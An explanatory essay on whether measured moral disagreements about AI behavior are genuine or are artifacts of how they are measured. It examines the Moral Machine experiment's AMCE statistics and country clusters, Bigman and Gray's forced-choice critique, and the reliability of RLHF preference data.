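# Are Measured Moral Disagreements About AI Behavior Real or Produced by the Way They Are Measured?

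## What it means for a measured disagreement to be real

People disagree about how AI systems should behave, and over the past decade researchers have tried to measure how much. They run surveys on which lives a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and they pay people to judge which chatbot answers are helpful or harmful. The results usually show differences between individuals, social groups and countries. Some of these differences reflect what people think, while others come from how the researchers asked the questions, whom they asked, or how they combined the answers.

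Disagreements of the second kind can be large. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked American and British respondents whether a self-driving car should spare women or men. Among those who had to pick one, 87.7% picked women. Among those randomly assigned to a version that also let them say the car should treat both alike, 97.9% chose that answer. The two results are compatible, since someone can think that sex should not count and still choose women when equal treatment is not an option. But a carmaker who saw only the first result would form a very different idea of public opinion from one who saw only the second.

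### Surveys and preference datasets

The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, a website where millions of visitors were shown pairs of fatal accidents and chose one from each pair. Such surveys describe opinion, and manufacturers don't have to act on them.

Preference datasets, which are collections of human ratings or comparisons of AI outputs, have a more direct effect because developers train models on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of RLHF. Human annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, or score a single answer. Developers then train a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. The reward model replaces the annotators in this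 last step, so if they tended to prefer an answer for its phrasing, the language model learns the phrasing.

RLHF works as intended only if each annotator has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the right signal when annotators disagree. Critics have mostly criticized the pooling, arguing that a majority vote erases legitimate differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two assumptions. They argue that nobody can sensibly decide how to combine preferences before knowing whether the ratings are preferences.

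### What goes into an answer

An elicitation instrument is everything a researcher uses to obtain a judgment: the question, answer options, scale, scenario, interface and instructions. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to AI evaluation, and they also count the rules for scoring and combining answers as part of the instrument. An artifact is a pattern in the answers that comes from the instrument, the sample or the analysis rather than from the respondents' views.

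As a rough model, then:

answer = the person's view + the instrument's effect + chance

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, estimated something close to this for American politics. They used a survey that asked the same people 13 policy questions in January and again in February 2014. They treated each answer as the sum of a part predictable from the person's general ideology, a part specific to that person and issue that stayed the same in both months, and a part that changed between them. Ideology accounted for about one seventh of the variation, and stable personal views and instability for three sevenths each.

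Their model has no separate term for the instrument's effect on answers, and it could not have had one with only one set of questions. Asking the same questions again separates chance variation from stable answers, but it doesn't separate a person's view from the effect of the instrument. If a wording pushes everyone the same way, comparing respondents won't reveal it. If one person misreads a question the same way both times, the misreading becomes part of the estimate of that person's "stable personal view".

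Chance also has a large effect on survey answers. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) found that across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. If everyone answered at random, 50% would. Jenke and King distinguish this problem from slanted wording. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion may produce many more pro-life answers, but they would not expect people to switch sides more often if the word appears both times.

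Methodologists distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. It is valid to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to capture. A textbook from Lumen Learning gives guessing people's weight as an example of an unreliable method, and compares a reliable but invalid one to shots that land close together but away from the target. The abortion question with "baby" in it could likewise produce consistent answers without capturing what it is supposed to capture.

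More data helps with reliability but not validity, because collecting more answers to a slanted question does not remove the slant. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an analysis of 889 datasets, reports that longer tests and more response categories both raise reliability, although lengthening a test brings only about half the gain that the textbook formula predicts. A single choice between two accidents or two chatbot answers lacks both advantages, since it is one question with two possible responses.

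### Answers with no settled view behind them

The rough model assumes that the person has a view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no view on many public issues. When asked the same question months apart, they gave answers that looked close to random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. The respondent has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot answers. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

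Researchers still dispute how far Converse's argument reaches. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attribute voters' apparent incoherence to measurement error in single questions, and find steadier preferences when they average many questions on a topic. Jenke and King also doubt that a lack of opinions explains most of the instability, and attribute much of it to randomness in how people decide. Both replies concern politics, where people have had years to form opinions, but few people have spent that long considering how a chatbot should handle a question about a celebrity's morals. Lauderdale and colleagues would expect more instability on less prominent issues, which suggests that Converse's worry applies more to AI behavior than to taxes or abortion.

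There is also a middle case, the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic's (1995) review of the experiments, *The Construction of Preference*, supports the view that preferences do not exist until people are asked for them, at least for choices that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar.

A constructed preference is still some evidence. Someone who prefers one answer over another in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. But because preferences can be constructed, disagreements can be more or less real, and some exist only when the question is asked in particular ways.

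### Three claims that reports run together

"People disagree about what AI should do" can mean that individuals disagree, that groups differ on average, or that the majorities in two groups want opposite things. These claims require different evidence, and measurement errors affect them differently.

In an invented case, 80% of people in country A and 60% in country B think a car should spare the young over the old. The countries differ by 20 points, but most people in both would spare the young. Two people drawn at random from B disagree 48% of the time, while one person from A and one from B disagree 44% of the time. The table adds two measurement faults to this case, one at a time.

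| | Country A | Country B | Gap | Two people in A disagree | Majorities opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people hold | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 32% | No |
| A wording lowers support by 15 points in both countries | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 46% | Yes |
| Two in five respondents answer at random | 68% | 56% | 12 points | 44% | No |

The slanted wording doesn't change the gap between the countries, but it creates opposing majorities where there were none. Random answering makes a study overstate disagreement between individuals and, in the same data, understate disagreement between groups such as countries.

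Real careless answers may not be as evenly random as coin tosses. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that unstable answers cancel out.

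### Tests of a real disagreement

The most obvious test of whether a disagreement is real is whether it lasts. If two people would each have given the opposite answer a month later, their disagreement is little evidence of their views. For a claim about groups, the gap between the groups has to last, and it can do so even when many individuals change their answers, because some of those changes cancel out.

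A real disagreement should also persist when researchers reword the question without changing its meaning. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same fact, so if people disagree when given one description but not the other, the wording is at least partly causing the disagreement.

For a disagreement to be real, the people who disagree must also have answered the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on. Even if each annotator applies their own reading consistently, their ratings will differ, and repeating the question won't show that they were rating different things. To find out, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the word, or check statistically whether the question works the same way in every group,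 a condition called measurement invariance.

Changing the method altogether is a harder test. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Neither wording was slanted. People who chose favored the attribute they considered most important, lives saved, while people who filled in the number had to weigh it against cost.

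The Moral Machine team raised the same possibility in its published reply to Bigman and Gray. The team wrote that the two methods might measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or might bring out different parts of preferences that were not yet settled. Agreement between methods would favor the first explanation. Wallach and colleagues call such agreement convergent validity, and add that the comparison is only as good as the second instrument, which must also be validated.

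Last, a view should fit with the person's other judgments or with their behavior. Behavior is hard to observe for self-driving cars. The Moral Machine team noted in 2020 that nobody could yet record actual consumer choices, so researchers had to rely on hypothetical ones. Fit with other judgments is easier to check but also easier to misread. Lauderdale and colleagues found that Americans' views on immigration and marijuana were comparatively stable, yet almost impossible to predict from their positions on other issues. Those views seem real even though they don't belong to a broader system of beliefs.

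Passing one of these tests is therefore little evidence of passing the others. The annotator with a private meaning for "helpful" passes the test of stability over time but fails the test of shared reading. A majority for the life-saving program might appear every time people choose but disappear when they match numbers instead. A pass in one context also may not hold in another. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which would include a new country.

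The same tests apply to agreement, because an instrument can hide a disagreement as well as create one. A forced choice doesn't distinguish people who favor women from people who think sex is irrelevant. Adding an option to treat the sexes equally separates the two groups, but if nearly everyone chooses it, the answers vary little, which can hide other differences. A majority vote gives the same label to a prompt that split annotators 51 to 49 and one that split them 99 to 1.

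### Why the distinction matters

A better questionnaire will not remove a disagreement between people who hold different values. In that case, developers can have the model adapt to each user or represent several positions, or they can settle the matter by a procedure that the losing side can accept. If the disagreement comes from the way it was measured, the remedy is to fix the measurement. For example, if annotators disagree because they read the word "helpful" differently, tailoring a chatbot to each reading would build that ambiguity into the product. The opposite mistake is to treat a minority's considered view as noise and remove it from the data.

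Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, interpreting constructed preferences with caution, and reserving pluralistic methods for preferences that pass the tests. When they removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unclear whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

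## How the Moral Machine turns clicks into national differences

The Moral Machine is the main source for the claim that countries disagree about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its visitors chose between accidents rather than answering that question in general terms, and the researchers calculated each country's preferences from those choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps.

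### Thirteen dilemmas per session

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016, and the published analysis covers 39.6 million decisions that about 2.3 million people made up to December 2017. Each screen showed a self-driving car with failed brakes that could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill a different group. Visitors clicked on an outcome to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They could not answer that the difference between the groups shouldn't matter.

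A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: women against men, younger against older, fit against less fit, higher against lower status, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth was completely random. Three more attributes, making nine in all, varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

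A program filled each side with one to five characters from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. In a gender dilemma, it put the female version of each character on one side and the male version on the other, so an elderly woman was matched with an elderly man. Everything else, including whether the characters were crossing legally, varied at random and so could not explain a preference for women.

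The nine attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas, which is why the project needed so many visitors. With so many dilemmas, almost nobody saw the same one twice, so the data can't show how often a person would have repeated an answer.

The researchers assigned each visitor to a country by IP address, so a Brazilian who opened the site in Tokyo counted towards Japan. Visitors chose to come to the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country. The paper lists only one exclusion for its main analysis. It removed answers that took more than 30 minutes, which were fewer than one in a thousand, but kept very fast clicks.

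### From choices to an effect

The team summarized the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how much an attribute changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σₓ [P(spared | younger, x) − P(spared | older, x)] × P(x)

Here x is one combination of the other attributes, such as pedestrians crossing legally in the car's path, and P(x) is the weight of that combination. To estimate the AMCE, Awad and colleagues turned each dilemma into two rows of data, one per group, with a 1 if the visitor spared the group and a 0 if not. They then regressed that number on the attribute. The site showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than the others, so they reweighted the data to correct the imbalance.

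The formula becomes much simpler when every dilemma sets one trait directly against its opposite. If visitors spare the younger group in a share p of the dilemmas, they spare the older group in the remaining 1 − p, so:

AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The worldwide AMCE for sparing the young was 0.49, which means about three quarters of the choices spared the younger group. Visitors also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. They barely preferred keeping the car on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or 53% of choices.

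These effect sizes depend partly on which dilemmas are included. Late in the project, the site added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, and the team left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, because in a choice between two young groups, for example, a young group dies whatever the visitor prefers. The effect of age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if visitors' preferences stayed the same.

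The label "sparing the young" also covers three kinds of choice: children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. In a hypothetical case where the three are equally common, people in country A spare children over anyone else 90% of the time but treat adults and the elderly alike. People in country B treat children and adults alike but spare either of them over the elderly 90% of the time. Both countries spare the younger group in 77% of choices and get an AMCE of 0.53, even though people in country A want to protect children and people in country B give less weight to the elderly.

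### How many people, or how strongly

The team took the AMCE from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Political scientists use this method to study what voters want in a candidate, and some have criticized how their colleagues interpret the results. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, because it combines how many people favor something with how strongly they favor it.

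Suppose 60% of a country's visitors slightly favor pedestrians over passengers. They often decide by age or numbers instead, so they spare the pedestrians in only 60% of dilemmas. The other 40% strongly favor passengers and spare them in 90% of dilemmas. Visitors then spare pedestrians in 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% of choices, so the AMCE for sparing pedestrians is −0.20 even though most visitors favor them.

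A reversal like this is plausible for weak effects and nearly impossible for strong ones. If everyone makes the same number of choices and the worldwide AMCE is 0.49, at least 49% of visitors must spare the young more than half of the time. The share of visitors who lean towards the young could therefore be anywhere from about half to all of them. Similarly, a gap between two countries may mean that more people in one country favor the young, or that equally many do but give age more weight against other considerations.

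*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE on the grounds that real candidates always differ in more than one respect, so the strength of voters' preferences affects the result. The AMCE gives the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. The defense also applies to cars if the aim is to predict how often the public would approve of a car's decision across a mixture of accidents. It doesn't help a legislature that wants to know how many citizens think age should count, which requires counting people.

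*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2020) identifies a different problem. An AMCE is relative to a baseline, so comparisons between groups of respondents can change size or even sign when the analyst picks another baseline. The paper recommends comparing marginal means, which here are the shares of dilemmas in which each group spares a given character. Suppose one country spares girls 65% of the time and adults 50%, while another spares girls 60% of the time and adults 40%. Relative to adults, the second country seems to favor girls more, by 20 points rather than 15, although it spares girls less often.

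The criticism applies to the Moral Machine's ranking of individual characters, which uses an ordinary adult as the baseline, but it hardly affects the nine main attributes. Each of these has only two opposed values, so changing the baseline flips the sign of the effect in every country, and the gap between two countries' AMCEs is always exactly twice the gap between their shares.

### From 130 countries to three clusters

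To compare countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. The samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. If 101 people complete one session each, they make about 200 choices about age, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 on the AMCE for age. For the largest sample, the margin is about ±0.002. Both countries then enter the next step as one point each.

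That step is standardization. For each attribute, the team subtracted the average of all countries from a country's AMCE and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries are spread:

z = (country's AMCE − average AMCE) / standard deviation

A z-score of 0 therefore means an average preference, and a negative score means a weaker preference than average. Suppose the average preference for sparing the young is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A country at 0.60 gets a score of +2 and a country at 0.40 gets −2, which puts them at opposite ends of the chart. Yet people in the first country spare the younger group in 80% of dilemmas, and people in the second spare it in 70%.

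Standardizing also gives all nine attributes the same influence. In Awad and colleagues' plots, the AMCEs for keeping the car on course run from about 0 to 0.09, while those for sparing humans over pets run from about 0.3 to 0.7. In shares of choices, the first range is less than 5 percentage points wide and the second about 20. After standardization, a country can stand out as much on the first attribute as on the second. The team had a good reason to standardize, because otherwise the attributes with the widest spread would have largely determined the grouping. But the distance between two countries on the map therefore can't be used to judge how often their people would choose differently.

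The grouping itself used Ward's method. It starts with every country as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until only one is left. The result is a tree, and the team cut it where it had three main branches:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, but also Brazil, Vietnam and Tunisia.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, China and Taiwan along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
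- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, plus France and several places with French ties, and also Hungary and Mongolia.

Ward's method would produce three branches even if countries varied smoothly with no natural gaps, so the three clusters are weak evidence of three moral cultures. At three clusters, Ward's method did not score best on either of the team's two measures of fit. K-means scored best on one, and a different way of merging clusters scored best on the other. The team's better evidence is a comparison with an existing map of world cultures. When they cut the tree into nine clusters and paired each with one of the map's nine cultural groups, 54% of countries fell into matching pairs, far more than under random assignment. The three main clusters also reappeared, with small changes, when the team used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions.

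### What happens when others reuse the scores

The project's public website, *Welcome to the Moral Machine Results Visualizer*, lets anyone click on a country and compare it with the world average. The country scores on the project's portal are not AMCEs. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, traced them to a formula that stretches each attribute from 0 to 1 over 117 ranked countries:

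score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives because its preference for doing so is the weakest of any country, but its visitors still spared the larger group more than twice as often as the smaller one. In the published data, Japan's AMCE is 0.374, which means they spared the larger group in 69% of dilemmas. A reader who sees only the score could easily conclude that the Japanese don't care about the number of lives.

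The table shows the portal's scores for age in the four countries of the audit. The last two columns are back-calculated from figures in Ng and Kasneci, who report the highest AMCE for age with and without two small territories, Guernsey and Réunion, and how much the scores change when those territories are left out. Together, these figures imply that the lowest country's AMCE is about 0.32.

| Country | Portal score, sparing the young | Approximate AMCE | Choices sparing the younger group |
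|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |

On the portal, the American score for age is more than six times the Chinese score, but the shares of choices differ by about 7 percentage points. Two random American choices differ on age about 38% of the time, two random Chinese choices about 44% of the time, and a random American and a random Chinese choice about 42% of the time. Most of the disagreement about age is therefore within each country.

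A rescaled score also depends on which other countries are in the set. Guernsey has the highest AMCE for age, at 0.6421, and Réunion is next, at 0.5979. Without them, the maximum falls to 0.5853, and scores for the audited countries rise by up to 0.12 even though the answers from those countries are unchanged. Small samples vary more by chance, so small places are more likely than large ones to set the ends of such a scale.

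Ng and Kasneci used the scores to test four language models in the role of robots deciding whom to help first. They checked whether a model favored the young, the larger group or people of higher status more strongly in countries where the Moral Machine had found more of that preference. Across 57,600 decisions, the models' ranking of the countries was almost unrelated to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.086 on a scale from −1 to 1.

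The audit's main test avoids problems of scale by using only the order of the countries, which rescaling doesn't change. The audit also states that every country leans the same way on all three attributes, although it calls a score of 0.50 the median preference when its formula makes it the midpoint between the two extremes. But a test based on order gives the one-point difference between Mexico and the United States as much weight as the eight-point difference between Mexico and China. And in nearly half of the cases that pitted many people against few, a model behaved identically in all four countries, which the audit classifies as cultural blindness. A model that always helps the larger group ignores differences in how strongly each country prefers that choice, but it doesn't go against the majority of choices in any country.

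Researchers have also reused the Moral Machine's country clusters to study language models. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in ten languages and assigned each language to the cluster that held most of the countries where it is official. This rule classified French as Western, although the original analysis put France in the Southern cluster.

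Other researchers use the worldwide AMCEs as a standard of human morality. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's alignment as the distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones. A model that spared the younger group every time would have an AMCE of 1.00 for age, which is 0.51 away from the human value, even though it always made the choice that people made three times out of four. The human value is lower partly because it averages over people who disagreed with each other and people who clicked carelessly, neither of which affects a single consistent model.

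### The agreement in the original results

Awad and colleagues did not present their results as evidence of deep conflict. Almost half a million visitors answered a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics split people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly. When the team put all six characteristics into one analysis, every effect was below 0.1. Most notably, men were less inclined to spare women, and religious people were more inclined to spare humans over pets. The paper prints these effects as 0.06% and 0.09%, but given the scale they are probably 6 and 9 percentage points.

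Countries also agreed on direction. Ng and Kasneci checked the published file and found that all 130 favored the young, the larger group and people of higher status. The original team concluded that the disagreements were substantial but might not prevent a shared machine ethics, and warned that differences between the clusters could cause problems.

Individual choices still differed. A quarter of the choices about age spared the older group, and answers to the six survey questions explain little of that variation. Some of it may reflect views unrelated to demographics, and some may come from other features of the dilemmas or from chance.

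In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) modeled individuals instead of averages. They described each of 137 Moral Machine users by weights learned from that person's choices, then simulated 60 votes on 100 possible policies. In every vote, at least one policy had everyone's approval. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the users never said which policies they could accept. The researchers generated the approvals from the weights, and a stricter rule could have removed the unanimity.

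### How careless clicks can create a national difference

Suppose that a share e of clicks is the reverse of what the visitor intended, because of haste, a misread icon or boredom. If people mean to spare the younger group in a share p of dilemmas, the recorded share is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Putting this into 2p − 1 gives:

measured AMCE = (1 − 2e) × true AMCE

| Reversed clicks | Measured AMCE when the true value is 0.60 | Recorded choices sparing the young |
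|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 68% |

Two countries with identical views would thus appear 0.12 apart if one had 10% reversed clicks and the other 20%. This false gap is nearly as large as the gap of about 0.14 between the United States and China, and a larger sample wouldn't shrink it. Random clicks have the same effect, but half of them happen to match the person's view, so 20% random clicks distort the result as much as 10% reversed ones.

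Attention may have affected the answers. Visitors could open a written description of each dilemma, and the attributes had larger effects on the answers of those who did. Awad and colleagues concluded that their published figures may be too low. But the people who opened the descriptions may already have held stronger views, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from understanding the pictures.

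Carelessness can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it would shrink all nine of a country's preferences by the same proportion, and the published differences don't look like that. The Southern cluster has a stronger preference than the others for sparing women and fit people, but a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The Eastern cluster has a weaker preference for sparing the young, but it spares people who cross legally about as much as the other clusters do.

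If differences in how carefully people answered were the main cause, countries with a strong preference on one attribute should also have strong preferences on the others. Awad and colleagues found few such links among their 130 countries. The preferences for sparing more lives and for sparing the young were correlated at 0.65, and a shared cause such as carelessness could explain that link. But the preferences for sparing humans and for sparing the young were almost uncorrelated, at 0.004. Uneven care may well have changed the size of particular gaps, but it is unlikely to have produced the clusters by itself.

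A sincere moral rule can also produce some of the same results as careless clicking. Someone who thinks a car should never swerve will spare the young in about half of the dilemmas, just as a random clicker would. If 10% of a country's visitors follow that rule, the country's AMCE for staying on course goes up, which random clicking would not cause, but its other eight AMCEs shrink by a tenth.

Researchers can correct for careless answers if they know how common they are. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was random noise. They propose asking each respondent one question twice. If errors are independent and equally likely both times, and R is the share of people who give the same answer twice, then:

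1 − 2e = √(2R − 1)

Dividing the measured AMCE by this number gives the corrected AMCE. At Jenke and King's average of 23% changed answers, R is 0.77 and e is about 13%. The Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.49 for age would then become 0.67, which corresponds to sparing the younger characters in 83% of choices.

The correction assumes that people have a fixed view and sometimes fail to express it, which isn't true of someone who is torn. It also misses any error a person makes both times. To compare countries, researchers would need a separate R for each one. Applying one worldwide error rate of 10% to the two countries in the example would turn 0.48 and 0.36 into 0.60 and 0.45, which widens the measured gap even though the countries' real views don't differ.

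## Forced choice and the missing option to treat people alike

Correcting for careless clicks does not recover the views of people who answered carefully but had no option that matched what they thought, such as visitors who believed a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray argued that the lack of such an option produced the apparent wish to rank human lives by age, sex, fitness and status.

### Adding a third answer

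In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific, an online survey platform. Half were American and half British, and each sample roughly matched its country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers removed 647 who failed an attention check, which left 2,352.

The forced version of their survey had eight questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except humans against pets. One question asked whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other version added equal treatment as a third answer to every question.

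*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports the study's figures for age. In the version that forced a choice between children and the elderly, 96.1% saved the children. In the version that also allowed equal treatment, 77.3% chose it, 22.2% saved the children and 0.5% saved the elderly.

Because chance decided who saw which version, the two groups should have held much the same views. That makes it possible to estimate how supporters of equal treatment answer when they can't ask for it. If the 22.2% would save the children in either version, then:

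96.1% = 22.2% + 77.3% × t

Here t, the share of equal-treatment supporters who pick the children when they have to pick someone, is about 96%. The same calculation for sex shows that between 87% and 90% of them pick women. These people lean one way rather than choosing at random, and in a forced choice their lean toward children looks the same as a belief that cars should favor the young.

The effects in Bigman and Gray's forced survey differ a lot in size from the Moral Machine's, though they considered the results a close match. Moral Machine visitors spared the women in 56% of choices, an AMCE of 0.12, compared with 87.7% in the forced survey. One likely reason is that the survey question mentioned only sex, so respondents had to choose by sex. A Moral Machine dilemma also showed who was crossing legally and whether the car would have to swerve, so visitors who disregarded sex could use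 those details to decide.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team made a similar point in *Reply to*, their 2020 answer to the criticism. They wrote that visitors who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it in every dilemma. If millions had done so, age would have ranked at the bottom of the attributes, but it came near the top. This defense assumes that people who want a car to ignore age can and will ignore it themselves while looking at a picture of a child and an old man. The estimate of 96% suggests that many don't, at least when they have nothing else to decide by.

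### The wording of the third answer

The team objected mainly to the wording. Two of the three answers named a group to kill, while the third sounded better because it didn't mention killing. The team suggested that a car that treats both groups equally could just as accurately be described as one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues add that some respondents may have assumed nobody would die if they chose equal treatment.

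Bigman and Gray had tested for this problem in a second study, with 843 Americans from another online panel. In this study, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether someone is a man or a woman. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Fewer chose it for age (61.1%), and 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

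On four of the eight questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. The journal's version of the reply misprints this as a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%", but the University of Exeter's copy of the manuscript gives the correct range. The team attributed the fall to the new wording, which probably explains much of it. However, the second study also used a different panel and had no British respondents, so the comparison lacks the random assignment that made the first study convincing.

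The word "equally" was ambiguous in the question about numbers. In the first study, 39.7% said the car should treat many people and few people equally. Some of them may have meant that every life counts the same, which is normally a reason to save the larger group. With more explicit wording, only 17.9% wanted the car to disregard numbers, and 81.6% wanted it to save more lives.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

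In the third study, only about 10% chose the car that used personal features. This is strong evidence that people oppose using the whole set of features, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The question was itself a forced choice, and it offered no car for someone who wanted age to count but not gender or status. Sparing the young had more support in the second study, where 38.8% would have done so.

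Bigman and Gray also imagined a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean the public wants racist cars. They argued that the same reasoning applies to sexist, ageist and classist cars. The analogy is convincing for biases that people reject when they notice them. Whether people reject a preference for children over the elderly is a separate question, and the Moral Machine team had some evidence on it.

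### What visitors did with the sliders

After the 13 dilemmas, users could volunteer to explain their decisions. Those who did saw nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Users could move it towards the lives they wanted to save or leave it in the middle to treat both alike. Neither end mentioned killing. The team reported the settings of 585,531 users who moved at least one slider.

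The preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally were strong both in the dilemmas and on the sliders. The preferences for women, fit people, pedestrians and staying on course were weak in both, and their most common slider setting was the midpoint. Only the preference about social status differed clearly between the two. Visitors tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas, but on the slider they most often asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concluded that people may have an implicit bias against low-status victims and would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

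The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, calculated from the choices that user had just made, rather than in the middle. Between 33% and 99% of these users moved the slider, depending on the attribute. When someone left it in place, whether because they agreed with the estimate or couldn't be bothered to change it, the data included a forced-choice result as an explicit opinion.

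The estimates were also unreliable for individuals, because each session had only two dilemmas designed to test age. A visitor who ignored age and always kept the car on course would spare the younger group in both about a quarter of the time by chance. That visitor could then find the age slider already set towards the young.

The team therefore repeated its analysis with only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. The starting point may still have influenced the results, since people may move a slider part of the way and stop. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may also have been reluctant to contradict the decisions they had just made. They note that many users did move the sliders for age and numbers closer to the middle, which weakened those preferences somewhat but left them strong.

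The result for status is still a reason to take the sliders seriously. The status sliders also started from the user's own choices, and people moved them to the middle. If people were willing to correct a preference for doctors over homeless people, they could have corrected a preference for children too, but they mostly didn't move that slider all the way to the middle.

Status and legal crossing both had an AMCE of 0.35 in the dilemmas, so the forced choices did not reveal any difference in how people viewed them. On the sliders, only the preference for people who cross legally remained. Bigman and Gray's second study, which used different people and a different format, found the same contrast: 84.7% wanted status ignored, while a small majority wanted law-abiding people spared. Because the two methods have different faults, their agreement makes it less likely that those faults explain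 the contrast.

The two instruments gave different results on age. On the sliders, more people favored the young than chose the midpoint, while in both of Bigman and Gray's studies most people wanted age ignored.

### Ignoring age doesn't tell the car what to do

A car can't follow the instruction "treat them equally" when somebody has to die. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving likewise forbids a car's accident avoidance system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

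A rule like that only excludes certain reasons. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one accident to the next. All three are impartial, but only some are equal in the stronger sense of giving both people the same chance of surviving. If the car always stays on course, the woman dies because of where she was standing.

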